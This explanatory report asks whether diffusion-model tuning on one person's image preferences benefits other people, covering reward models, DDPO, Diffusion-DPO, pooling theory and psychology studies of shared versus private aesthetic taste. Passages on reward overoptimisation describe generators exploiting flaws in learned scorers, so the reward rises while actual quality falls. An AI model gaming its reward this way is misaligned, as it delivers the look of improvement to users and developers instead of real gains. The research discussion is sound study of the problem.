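# Do image preferences learned from one person's feedback carry over to other people?

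## How a diffusion model learns from one person's feedback, and what transfer means

Text-to-image generators make a picture from a written description, called a prompt. After the main training, developers usually tune them on human judgements so that people like the results better. Those judgements mostly come from thousands of people, but they can come from one person. For example, *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tuned the generator Stable Diffusion with about 500 judgements from a human evaluator.

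Suppose an illustrator who likes muted colours and empty backgrounds does the same over an evening, marking pictures according to that taste. By the end, the generator produces such pictures without being asked for them. The illustrator then gives the generator to a colleague who has provided no feedback. The colleague may find it better than the original, worse, or hardly different, depending largely on what the illustrator's feedback reflected. The illustrator will have marked down some pictures for six-fingered hands, which almost nobody wants, and marked up others for being grey, a taste the colleague may not share. In this report, the trainer is the person whose feedback tunes the model, and the recipient is the other person who uses or judges it.

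### How the picture gets made

The generators in question are diffusion models. During training, developers take real images and add random noise to them step by step until only noise is left. In the notation of Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, the noisy image at step t is

x_t = α_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and the two coefficients set the mix. A neural network receives x_t, the step number and a caption, and learns to predict ε. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time, while the prompt influences every step. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and decodes the result into pixels at the end.

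In this procedure, the network learns which images tend to go with which captions. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that this leaves it prone to wrong object counts, wrong colours and blurry output. The procedure doesn't measure what anyone likes, so preferences have to be added afterwards.

### From choices to scores

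They usually come in as preference pairs. A person sees two images for the same prompt and picks one, and the record holds the prompt, the winner and the loser. People find this easier than putting a number on a picture or describing their taste in words. A tuning method, however, generally needs numbers, and the standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, still treat as the default. It assigns each image a score r and says

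P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the illustrator's score is 1.5 for a muted picture A and 0.5 for a garish picture B, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the illustrator should pick A in roughly 73 of 100 such comparisons. In the formula, the other 27 are noise, such as a moment's inattention or a detail that happened to catch the eye. Even a perfect model of the illustrator would therefore mispredict about a quarter of these choices. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing on its own, and comparing it with another person's 1.5 can't show who likes the picture more.

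In practice the choices are known and the scores are not, so the scores have to be estimated from the choices. A reward model is a network that takes an image and its prompt and returns a score. The loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss.

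### From scores to a changed generator

One route from there is reinforcement learning. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DDPO, which treats the removal of noise as a chain of decisions. At each step the situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the decision is the next, slightly cleaner image. Only the finished picture earns a reward. The software generates a batch, scores the results, and then changes the network along

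Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, prompt) · r(x_0, prompt),

which makes every step on the way to a high-scoring picture more probable. Then it generates a new batch and repeats. The reward can be anything that returns a number. Black and colleagues used file size, and also an aesthetics predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, which turned naturalistic animals into artistic drawings. One person's verdicts would serve as well. More recent variants such as DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, which Lamba and colleagues survey, generate a group of images for one prompt and reward each image relative to the rest of the group, which keeps training stable on larger models.

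The known weakness of this route is that training can teach the generator to exploit flaws in the scorer. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev against a learned preference reward alone. The reward kept rising, while actual quality soon levelled off and then fell. Their reward model was based on about 5 million votes, and one fitted to a few hundred choices by one trainer presumably has more such flaws. A recipient of the tuned generator would get the effects of those flaws along with the trainer's taste.

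Diffusion-DPO trains the generator directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It adapts direct preference optimisation, which was built for language models, where one can calculate the probability of a given answer. That calculation is intractable for a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to both images in a pair and measures how well the network predicts that noise, compared with a frozen copy of the original network. Training lowers the prediction error on the preferred image and raises it on the rejected one, relative to the copy. Lamba and colleagues report that the original work tuned the generator SDXL on more than 851,000 pairs and improved both visual appeal and fidelity to the prompt. Dang and colleagues object that the method assumes all users want the same thing.

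Another approach leaves the generator unchanged and steers it as it makes each image. The simplest way is to make many images and keep the one with the highest score. Another is to adjust the starting noise. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compute which small change to the noise would raise a user's personal reward, apply it, and repeat this 30 times before delivering the image. GPT-5.5, given a profile of each user's past choices, picked the steered image over the ordinary one in 63% of comparisons, but the users themselves never saw the images. General quality scores barely changed, which suggests that the steering added something personal rather than simply making better images. In *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) rate steering as needing the least computation overall and reinforcement learning the most, but steering makes each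 image slower to produce.

Retraining a whole generator for each person would take a lot of computing resources, and Dang and colleagues call separate fine-tuning per person impractical. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids much of this by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them, expressed as a product of two thin matrices. A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix holds a million numbers, while a rank-8 correction needs 16,000, or 1.6% as many. Training takes less memory, and the result is a small file that anyone with the same base model can load, remove or share. Hiranaka and colleagues used LoRA for their tuning. Someone still has to spend time giving the feedback.

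The choice of method also affects what a recipient gets. With an adapter or a steering reward, the trainer's taste is stored in a separate part that the colleague in the example can switch off or replace. After full fine-tuning, it is spread through the model's weights.

### Pick-a-Pic and the one-score-for-everyone models

Much of the evidence on individual taste in generated images comes from one dataset, *Pick-a-Pic*. To collect it, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which people typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the loser, and they chose again. The team advertised the application on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and required a Gmail or Discord login. When they wrote the paper, they had gathered 968,965 rankings on 66,798 prompts from 6,394 users. Their own experiments used a filtered set with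 4,375 users in its training split. A second version of the dataset holds 851,293 pairs on 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

Each judgement in Pick-a-Pic carries an anonymised user identifier, so researchers can study one person's choices separately and test whether a model fits one user better than another. However, the users were volunteers interested in image generators, and Liu and colleagues warn that they may not represent anyone else. Researchers can also hardly use the dataset to measure how often two users agree, because people judged images made for their own prompts and two users would see the same pair only by accident.

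Kirstain and colleagues used the data to train PickScore, a reward model that became a standard tool. Two other reward models, ImageReward and HPSv2, date from the same year. ImageReward learned from 136,892 comparisons by hired annotators who followed set criteria, and HPSv2 learned from about 798,000 choices by 57 employed annotators. All three models take an image and a prompt and return one number, with no input about the viewer.

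The earlier figures show what that leaves out. Suppose the colleague scores the muted picture 0.2 and the garish one 1.0. The colleague then picks the muted picture 31% of the time, while the illustrator picks it 73% of the time. If a reward model is trained on equal numbers of choices from both, the muted picture wins 52% of the time in its training data. The model learns a score difference of 0.08, which is close to indifference, though neither person is indifferent.

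PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are now outdated as scorers, though still used as baselines. Su and colleagues found them near chance on several basic tests of counting and spatial relations. HPSv3, built on a much stronger vision-language model, replaced them, and newer models have since outperformed it. *HPSv3++* (2026) reaches 86.7% accuracy on HPSv3's own benchmark, 9.8 points above HPSv3. *DiT-Reward* (2026) beats HPSv3 on four benchmarks with the same training data. Ban and colleagues' reward model uses votes on more than 100 generators, cast up to June 2026. Backbones and vote counts have grown enormously in three years, but the models are still built on the assumption of one shared preference.

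### Four things that "transfer" can mean

A claim that learned preferences "generalise" may refer to any of the following.

| Kind | Who gives feedback | Who judges | Measurement that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer across prompts | The trainer | The trainer | Accuracy on the trainer's choices, or win rate over the untuned generator, on prompts absent from training |
| Transfer across people | The trainer | A recipient who has given no feedback | The same measures, with the recipient's choices |
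| Few-shot adaptation | Usually many people, then the recipient, who gives a handful of examples | The recipient | Gain over the same model with none of the recipient's examples |
| Population to individual | Many people | One person | Accuracy of the shared model on that person's choices, against a model fitted to that person |

Transfer across prompts is the least demanding kind, and the evidence for it is good. Black and colleagues tuned an image generator on prompts that combined 45 animals with three activities, and the effect carried over to new animals, household objects and new activities such as taking an exam. The reward came from an automatic judge of how well each picture matched its prompt, so the result is about the training method rather than any person's taste. Side effects carried over too, as nearly all the images drifted towards a cartoon style that nobody had asked for.

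A recipient's win rate over the untuned generator would not be enough to show what transfers between people. Suppose the colleague prefers the illustrator's version 60% of the time. That could reflect a shared liking for muted colours, or just fewer mangled hands. Telling these apart also requires comparing the illustrator's version with a generator tuned on many people's feedback. If the illustrator's version does no better, then it probably transferred only population preference, the part of preference that people share, and not the illustrator's private taste, the stable part that others do not share. No published study seems to have run this test on generators tuned by single people, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

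Few-shot adaptation differs from transfer across people in that the new user supplies examples of their own preferences. The two are often confused because the recipient is new to the model in both cases. Dang and colleagues report that four preference pairs from a new user gave their system an average win rate of 76% over the base generator, Stable Cascade, with GPT-4o as judge. This shows that a model can learn a newcomer's taste from a few examples, but it doesn't test whether one person's taste suits another.

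The last row covers transfer in the opposite direction, from the crowd to the individual, which has been measured directly. Bai and colleagues write each user's preference as a list of 50 weights on shared visual dimensions, a simple case of a user embedding (a list of numbers that represents one person's preferences). They split the weights into a part common to all users and a personal deviation. On 631 Pick-a-Pic users with 50 held-out pairs each, one set of weights for everybody predicted about 69.5% of choices, and personal weights about 77%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the shared part, and the personal part adds seven or eight points. Any test that splits Pick-a-Pic by pairs may overstate accuracy on fresh prompts. Users judged runs of images for one prompt, with the winner staying on screen, so a held-out pair may share its prompt or even an image with a training pair.

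PickScore predicted 70.5% of users' choices on unseen prompts, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing. (Random guessing scores above 50% because a prediction earns half a point when either it or the user's choice, but not both, is a tie.) Kirstain and colleagues kept the test prompts out of the training data but did not exclude the users who wrote them, so the test covers new prompts but not necessarily new people. The annotators were friends and colleagues of the research team who did not know what the user had hoped for, so their 68.0% reflects that as well as differences in taste.

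### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of how alike two people's preferences are is pairwise agreement, the share of preference pairs on which both choose the same image. Two people who pick at random agree half the time, so 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance alone would produce. With two options and no habit of favouring one side, p_e is 0.5, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.4. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means identical choices.

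Correcting for chance matters more when answers are lopsided. If two people each call 90% of images "good", they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of about 0.17. Agreement figures from studies that use ratings, ties or unequal categories therefore aren't directly comparable with raw percentages from two-way choices.

Pairwise agreement also gives a baseline for transfer between people. A reward model that copied all of the illustrator's choices, including slips, would match the colleague's choices as often as the illustrator does. If the illustrator and the colleague agree on 65% of pairs, the model would also agree with the colleague on 65%, however much feedback the illustrator gave. A model that averages out the illustrator's slips can match the colleague somewhat more often.

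## What theory says about predicting one person's choices from another's

How well a model of the illustrator predicts the colleague depends on how much taste the two have in common. To put a number on that, write each person's reward for an image x as a sum:

r_u(x) = G(x) + b_u(x)

Here G is the population preference, which is the same for everyone, and b_u is the private taste of person u. Private tastes average to zero across people because any nonzero average would be counted in G. The illustrator's aversion to six-fingered hands is part of G, and the liking for grey is part of b_u. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model, and some reward models that pool many users contain a version of it.

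On any preference pair, the trainer's score difference and the recipient's share the same change in G, and each adds a private change of its own. If private tastes are equally strong in both people and unrelated to each other, the correlation between the two differences is

ρ = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(b))

where Var is the variance across images. So ρ is the fraction of the variation in one person's scores that other people share.

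### From agreement to correlation

Researchers can't observe ρ directly, because people report choices rather than scores. They can work it out from pairwise agreement if they assume that the two people's differences are jointly Gaussian, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. Two people agree when both differences are positive or both are negative. Sheppard's theorem, which Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, use as a building block, puts the chance that both are positive at 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Two negatives are equally likely, so

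agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

We can picture the formula by drawing each person's taste as an arrow, with an angle θ between the arrows such that cos θ = ρ. A random pair of images is a random direction on the page, and each person picks image A if that direction lies within 90 degrees of their arrow. They disagree when the direction lies within 90 degrees of only one arrow. Such directions form two wedges, each with angle θ, so the probability of disagreement is θ/180°. When ρ is 0.5, θ is 60 degrees and the two people disagree on a third of pairs. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) contains a similar proof of an equivalent formula for agreement minus disagreement.

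In Peng, Bigham and Wu's *DesignPref* (2025), 20 professional designers agreed with each other on 62.4% of pairs of app screens on average. Solving the formula for ρ gives sin(π × 0.124), or about 0.38. Cohen's kappa for the same data is 0.25, so reading kappa as the fraction of taste that people share underestimates that fraction.

Even 0.38 is probably too low, because people also contradict themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that each designer would repeat 80% of their original choices if shown the same pairs a month later. The formula also works for one person on two occasions, and sin(π × 0.3) is about 0.81, so 81% of the variation behind a designer's choices would be stable and the rest would be slips. Slips by both designers would reduce the correlation between them to 81% of its value without slips, so the correlation between their stable tastes would be 0.38 / 0.81, or about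 0.47.

These numbers fix the best accuracy that a model could reach if it reproduced the underlying scores exactly and made no slips of its own:

| Perfect model of | Trainer's recorded choices | Recipient's recorded choices |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer's whole taste, G + b | 86% | 64% |
| The population preference G alone | 71% | 71% |

The trainer's own choices match the recipient's on 62.4% of pairs. Removing the trainer's slips adds less than two points, and also removing the trainer's private taste adds seven more, which brings the match to 71%. The 71% follows from the 62.4% alone, so it doesn't depend on the assumed repeat rate. Bai and colleagues found that personal weights did better than shared ones on Pick-a-Pic, which fits the order in the left-hand column.

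If a developer starts with a crowd-trained reward model and adds a few of the trainer's choices, the result falls between the two rows. This partly personalised model may suit the recipient better than a perfect model of the trainer would.

### When the trainer's taste picks the images

Tuning goes beyond predicting choices by moving the generator towards images that score highly. The simplest version is to generate 16 images for a prompt and keep the one the trainer likes best. We can measure each person's gain in standard deviations of their own scores across the generator's images. If the trainer's scores follow a bell curve, their expected gain from the best of 16 random images is about 1.77 standard deviations.

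Under the Gaussian assumption, an image that the trainer scores t standard deviations above average is ρ × t standard deviations above average for the recipient. With ρ at 0.38, the recipient gains 0.67 standard deviations from the trainer's pick (0.83 with the noise-corrected ρ of 0.47), compared with 1.77 from choosing personally. The recipient would still prefer the trainer's pick to a random image from the same generator about 69% of the time, only because the two share some preferences.

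*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) derives the same rule for a different problem, in which the measured reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for high measured reward raises both the true reward and the noise, and their shares of the gain are proportional to their variances. When a model trained on one person's feedback is used for someone else, the trainer's private taste corresponds to the noise.

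Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that picking the best of a few Gaussian draws describes the tuning of a real model well. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human judge, trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and optimised a language model's answers to score highly on these smaller models. The gain in true reward grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

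Their theory also limits how much reward can be gained from M comparisons. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the gain is at most √(2 log(1 + 2M)) standard deviations, which is 3.7 for 500 comparisons and 5.7 for 5 million. Ten thousand times as much feedback therefore raises the limit by only about half. For the trainer's own reward, having only a few hundred judgements from one person is less of a handicap than the raw counts suggest. The recipient still receives only the fraction ρ of the trainer's gain, and more feedback from the same trainer does not raise ρ.

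The fraction also depends on the generator. If the base model already satisfies the shared preferences, all 16 images have normal hands and match the prompt equally well. G is then the same for every candidate, and the trainer can choose only by private taste. The recipient's private taste is unrelated to the trainer's, so the recipient's expected gain is zero. The next table shows this change in the original units, with ρ starting at 0.38.

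| Shared variation left among the 16 images | ρ among them | Trainer's gain | Recipient's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.67 |
| Half | 0.23 | 1.59 | 0.37 |
| None | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |

The trainer's gain barely changes, but the average recipient's gain falls to zero. Some recipients will happen to like the trainer's choice, and others will be worse off than before. If this is right, transfer measured on an early generator such as Stable Diffusion, which still made many mistakes that everyone dislikes, will overstate how much a recipient benefits when someone else tunes a current one.

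### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that private tastes are unrelated, because they can also be opposed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models raters who share one reward but each multiply it by a personal scale, which can be negative. The paper treats a negative scale as a sign of a non-expert or adversarial rater, but in matters of taste it may just mean the rater has the opposite preference. If half of all people like muted pictures and half like garish ones, equally strongly, and the images differ in no other way, two random people agree on 50% of pairs. This gives a ρ of zero and a predicted gain of zero. Yet a pick by a trainer who likes muted pictures gives the full gain of 1.77 to others who like them and a loss of 1.77 to everyone else. Average agreement can't distinguish this population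 from one in which tastes are simply unrelated.

A single ρ is also too simple, because agreement depends on what is being judged. Among the designers, agreement ranged from about 54% for the most contested types of screen to 72% for forms, which corresponds to values of ρ from 0.13 to 0.64.

The Gaussian formula fails under heavy optimisation. Under the formula, the recipient's gain should keep growing for as long as the trainer's does, but Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall as they optimised harder. They attribute this mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a relation that holds among ordinary outputs weakens among extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better on average, but past some length extra words stop helping.

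The same can happen between two people even with a perfect model of the trainer's preferences. The illustrator likes empty backgrounds, and the colleague mildly prefers them too among ordinary pictures, because clutter is distracting. But once tuning has made the backgrounds nearly blank, only the illustrator still likes the results. Best-of-16 selection is fairly safe from this problem because it only chooses among images the base generator already produces. Long reinforcement learning runs are riskier, and flaws in the learned reward model make the problem worse.

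### More judgements or more raters

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows the trainer's taste exactly. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, asked how far off a model can be when it comes from a limited number of people. In their set-up, a developer samples m raters at random from a population, and each rater judges n pairs. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare the average loss on the collected judgements with the average loss over the whole population, including people who gave no feedback. For any given model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

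(1/(3m)) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B))], with g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance of the loss across examples from the same rater, and B is the variance of the average loss across raters. The number of examples per rater, n, divides only W. As n grows, W/n approaches zero but B doesn't change, so the bound levels off above zero. Increasing the number of raters, m, shrinks the whole expression towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/√m.

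To see the size of the effect, take a budget of 10,000 judgements, 95% confidence, and made-up but plausible variances of 0.04 for W and 0.01 for B:

| Raters | Judgements each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.49 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

The loss can't exceed 1, so a bound of 2.49 guarantees nothing. Smaller variances wouldn't help, because with one rater and 95% confidence the bound is at least 2.46 even if W and B are both zero. Barreto and colleagues extend the result to the model that training selects from a large class. This adds a penalty for the size of the class but doesn't change the roles of m and n.

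Despite the empty guarantee, a model trained on one person would work perfectly well for others if everyone had the same taste, but that person's feedback can't show whether they do. With unlimited feedback, the developer could learn G + b for the illustrator to any precision and still couldn't separate the two terms. The illustrator rejects six-fingered hands and bright colours with the same consistency, so the record doesn't show which dislike is common and which is personal. Telling them apart takes at least one more rater. The theorem also assumes a random sample of people, and someone who volunteers to spend an evening marking pictures is not randomly sampled.

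Adding a few trainers would improve predictions a good deal. Under the Gaussian model and the designers' figures, a perfect model of one trainer predicts 64% of a recipient's choices. Averaging the rewards of two trainers raises this to 66%, and averaging five raises it to 69%. The limit as more trainers are added is 71%.

The paper's experiments used text rather than images, and the raters were simulated. Barreto and colleagues took about 61,000 pairs of chatbot answers and defined 13 measurable features, such as length, the share of adverbs and the share of words repeated from the question. Each simulated rater liked or disliked each feature and chose the answer with the higher total score. The researchers trained their model on 20 to 100 raters and tested it on 500 others. The model, which they call a reward-feature model, learns one set of features shared by all raters and a separate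 set of weights for each rater. For a new rater, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights.

Accuracy on the 500 newcomers rose with the number of training raters, as the theory predicts. However, the team lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, to keep the judgements per rater equal, so the runs with more raters also used more data in total. The results therefore don't cleanly separate the effect of more raters from the effect of more data. They also measure few-shot adaptation, because every newcomer supplied examples. The model correctly predicted 55% of a newcomer's choices with one example, 59% with five, 71% with ten and 79% with 90.

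In the same paper, the team also trained an ordinary reward model on the same data without identifying which rater made each choice, then refitted its last layer to each new rater with ten examples. The refitted model did no better than the version with no personal fitting. The features it had learned apparently weren't the ones along which people differ. A model trained on one person has the same handicap, because its training data contain no differences between people. Applying this result to one rater is an extrapolation, though, since the model in the comparison learned from 60.

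A more realistic test used existing reward models, trained on real people's preferences, as simulated users and held one out each time. The reward-feature model matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases. But the team had first removed the pairs on which nearly all the simulated users agreed, which favours any method that models disagreement.

### What a pooled model learns

When one rater is too few, pooling many recovers G in the Gaussian case, but the general result is more complicated. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here equals the average probability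 that a random rater prefers the option to a randomly chosen one. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

The Borda winner can lose to another option in a straight vote. The proof of a related proposition contains a three-group example that also works for pictures. Suppose the model has to rank muted, balanced and garish versions of the same scene.

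| Share of raters | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Muted | Balanced | Garish |
| 30% | Balanced | Garish | Muted |
| 10% | Garish | Balanced | Muted |

The muted version beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. The balanced version gets 40% against muted and 90% against garish. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model amounts to choosing scores that reproduce each option's total wins. Those totals are 1.2 for muted, 1.3 for balanced and 0.5 for garish, so balanced gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 54% of people will choose balanced over muted, but only 40% do.

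Nobody in the table holds the ranking the model has learned, which is balanced, then muted, then garish. *PEBS* (2026), a method for correcting differences between raters, is motivated by the same problem, that naive pooling fits an average rater who matches no actual one. Pooling may still serve recipients better than relying on one person's feedback. A generator tuned to the pooled scores gives 30% of people their favourite and the other 70% their second choice. A generator tuned by one person from the largest group gives 60% their favourite and 40% the version they like least. If that person comes from the smallest group instead, 60% get their least favourite.

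Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which pooling does rank options by average reward. People's deviations from the average must be independent across options and have the same distribution for each, apart from some unusual distributions. This holds if private taste is equally strong for every image, but fails if some images divide people more than others. In the example, the 60% group likes muted very strongly and the other groups are lukewarm about everything, so the average reward for muted is more than twice that for balanced. The model can't detect this because a choice doesn't record how much the person cared. A further theorem in the paper shows that no method relying on comparisons alone can always recover the average, because the same 50–50 split can come from a population that gains on average from an option or from one that loses by it.

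Their proposed remedy is a reward model that returns a spread as well as a score for each option, with a wide spread indicating disagreement. They tested it on chatbot answers that raters had judged by two different standards, helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained on one standard at a time, the visible content explained 89% and 77% of the variation in reward. When they mixed the two, it explained 53%, even though the model had no information about which standard applied to which judgement. An image reward model could use the same method to find the pictures people disagree about, but it would need feedback from several raters. A model trained on one person could detect only that person's inconsistencies, and the illustrator's firm liking for grey would look like a preference everybody shares.

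## How far people agree when they judge images

Whether the illustrator's feedback can help the colleague depends largely on ρ, the fraction of taste that people share. Psychologists have long estimated that fraction for photographs of faces, and for a long time many of them overestimated it. They had people rate the same faces, computed Cronbach's alpha, which was usually above 0.9, and concluded that people agree about who is attractive.

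Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, explained that a high alpha doesn't show that individuals agree closely. Alpha estimates how well the average ratings of one group would match those of another group of the same size, and averages become more stable as groups grow, even if their members agree only slightly. Eighty raters whose scores correlate at only 0.10 still give an alpha of 0.90. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, people rated the beauty of a standard set of photographs. The average ratings from one half of the participants correlated at 0.976 with those from the other half, while the ratings of two individuals correlated at about 0.40. A reward model trained on a crowd's ratings can therefore predict the crowd's average very well but any one member's ratings only moderately well.

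A low correlation between two people's ratings doesn't prove that their tastes differ, though. If each person's ratings also correlated at only 0.40 with their own ratings of the same images a week later, everything stable in those ratings would be shared, and the rest would be random error.

### What a second rating adds

Suppose most people rate a picture 4 out of 7 and the illustrator rates it 6. The two extra points could reflect private taste or a slip, and one rating isn't enough to tell which. If the illustrator gives it another 6 a week later, private taste is more likely. Researchers can repeat this test across many pictures and raters, checking whether each person differs from the average in the same way both times. Slips on different days are unrelated, so they cancel out, and the differences that repeat reflect private taste.

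Hönekopp turned this into a "beholder index", the variance from private taste divided by the variance from private and shared taste together, so ρ is one minus the index. A second version also counts differences in raters' average scores as private taste, because someone who gives every face a low score may really like them all less. These differences cancel when a rater chooses between two images, so the first version is the relevant one here.

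In Hönekopp's first experiment, 31 people rated 77 photographs of white faces on a seven-point scale and rated them again a week later. Shared taste explained 34% of the variance, private taste 33% and slips 18%, and generosity explained most of the rest. The index was 0.49, which means that about half of stable taste in these faces was private. It rose to 0.56 when Asian, Black and white raters judged a mixed set of 60 faces, where one rater ranked the most popular face first and another ranked it 30th. Among 100 students who judged 54 faces, it was 0.44.

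These figures depend heavily on which faces people compare. Hönekopp split each set into faces of middling average appeal and faces from the top and bottom quarters. The index rose to 0.84 among the middling faces and fell to 0.35 among the extremes. The variance from private taste was similar in both groups (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance from shared taste was 0.13 among the middling faces and 1.26 among the extremes. This supports the earlier prediction that a recipient gains less from someone else's choices as generators improve.

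### Faces, landscapes and paintings

Subject matter makes a large difference as well. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method with 95 women, 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces. The researchers picked images that varied widely in appeal, so that a narrow range wouldn't inflate private taste. Among the women who judged by their own taste, the index was still 0.74 for the paintings, against 0.36 for the faces. The Gaussian formula turns such values into the share of preference pairs on which two people would agree if neither made any slips:

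| Images | Source | ρ | Agreement without slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of middling appeal | Hönekopp | 0.16 | 55% |
| Abstract paintings | Leder and colleagues | 0.26 | 58% |
| Faces, full sets | Hönekopp | 0.44 to 0.56 | 65% to 69% |
| Faces chosen to vary in appeal | Leder and colleagues | 0.64 | 72% |
| Most and least attractive faces | Hönekopp | 0.65 | 73% |

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared five kinds of image, with different people judging each kind. They measured how well each person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated these correlations from the open data as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for interiors, 0.38 for building exteriors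 and 0.31 for artworks. A person's ratings correlate more strongly with an average than with another individual's ratings. Converted to preference pairs, these values imply that two people would agree on roughly 76% of pairs of faces, 62% of landscapes and 54% of artworks, counting disagreements caused by slips.

People repeated their own ratings about equally well for all five kinds of image, so carelessness doesn't explain the low agreement on art. A second experiment showed the same people both landscapes and building exteriors and again found more agreement on the landscapes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), the ranking also held when people pressed keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen, which measures wanting rather than stated liking. The team suggests that faces and landscapes affect everyone's daily decisions in similar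 ways, while art and architecture don't, which is plausible but untested. Whatever the cause, the colleague should benefit much more if the illustrator tunes a generator on portraits than on abstract compositions.

Leder and colleagues told half of their participants to ignore their own taste and rate each image as others would. This reduced the private share only from 0.74 to 0.68 for paintings and from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces, so people evidently know what others find attractive, but at only 0.64 for paintings. Asking a trainer to judge on other people's behalf would therefore probably help least with images like paintings, on which tastes differ more.

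### Twins

Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues used twins in 2015 to test whether shared genes and a shared home produce shared taste, which would make a trainer's relatives good recipients. They also ran an online test that drew more than 35,000 people, according to Medical News Today. They found that two people's preferences for faces agree about 50%, a widely quoted result. This figure isn't equivalent to Hönekopp's similar one, because Germine's team squared the correlations before comparing agreement between people with each person's own consistency. The square root gives a ρ of about 0.7, so their raters shared more taste than Hönekopp's did. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* sums up the twin result by noting that even identical twins don't agree. The team attributed the remaining differences mostly to experiences unique to each person.

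*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the ratings from these 1,547 twins, which also covered scenes and abstract images. Averaged across the three kinds of image, the correlation between two people's ratings was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Those correlations would mean about 72%, 70% and 68% agreement on preference pairs. All three figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers dropped participants who rated the same images inconsistently. Even so, an identical twin would agree with the trainer on only about four more pairs in a hundred than a stranger.

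Like the other studies, the reanalysis found that taste varied most from person to person for abstract images. But it found more agreement about scenes than about faces, the reverse of Vessel's order. Differences between raters, including how generously they scored, explained 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. The exact ranking of these categories probably depends on which pictures a team chooses.

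### Who disagrees, and about what

People vary widely around the average correlation. In the study of photographs, 80% of people had an average correlation with the others between 0.2 and 0.5. About 15% were above that range and 5% were below it, including a few with negative correlations. Those few would, on average, be worse off with images tuned to someone else's preferences.

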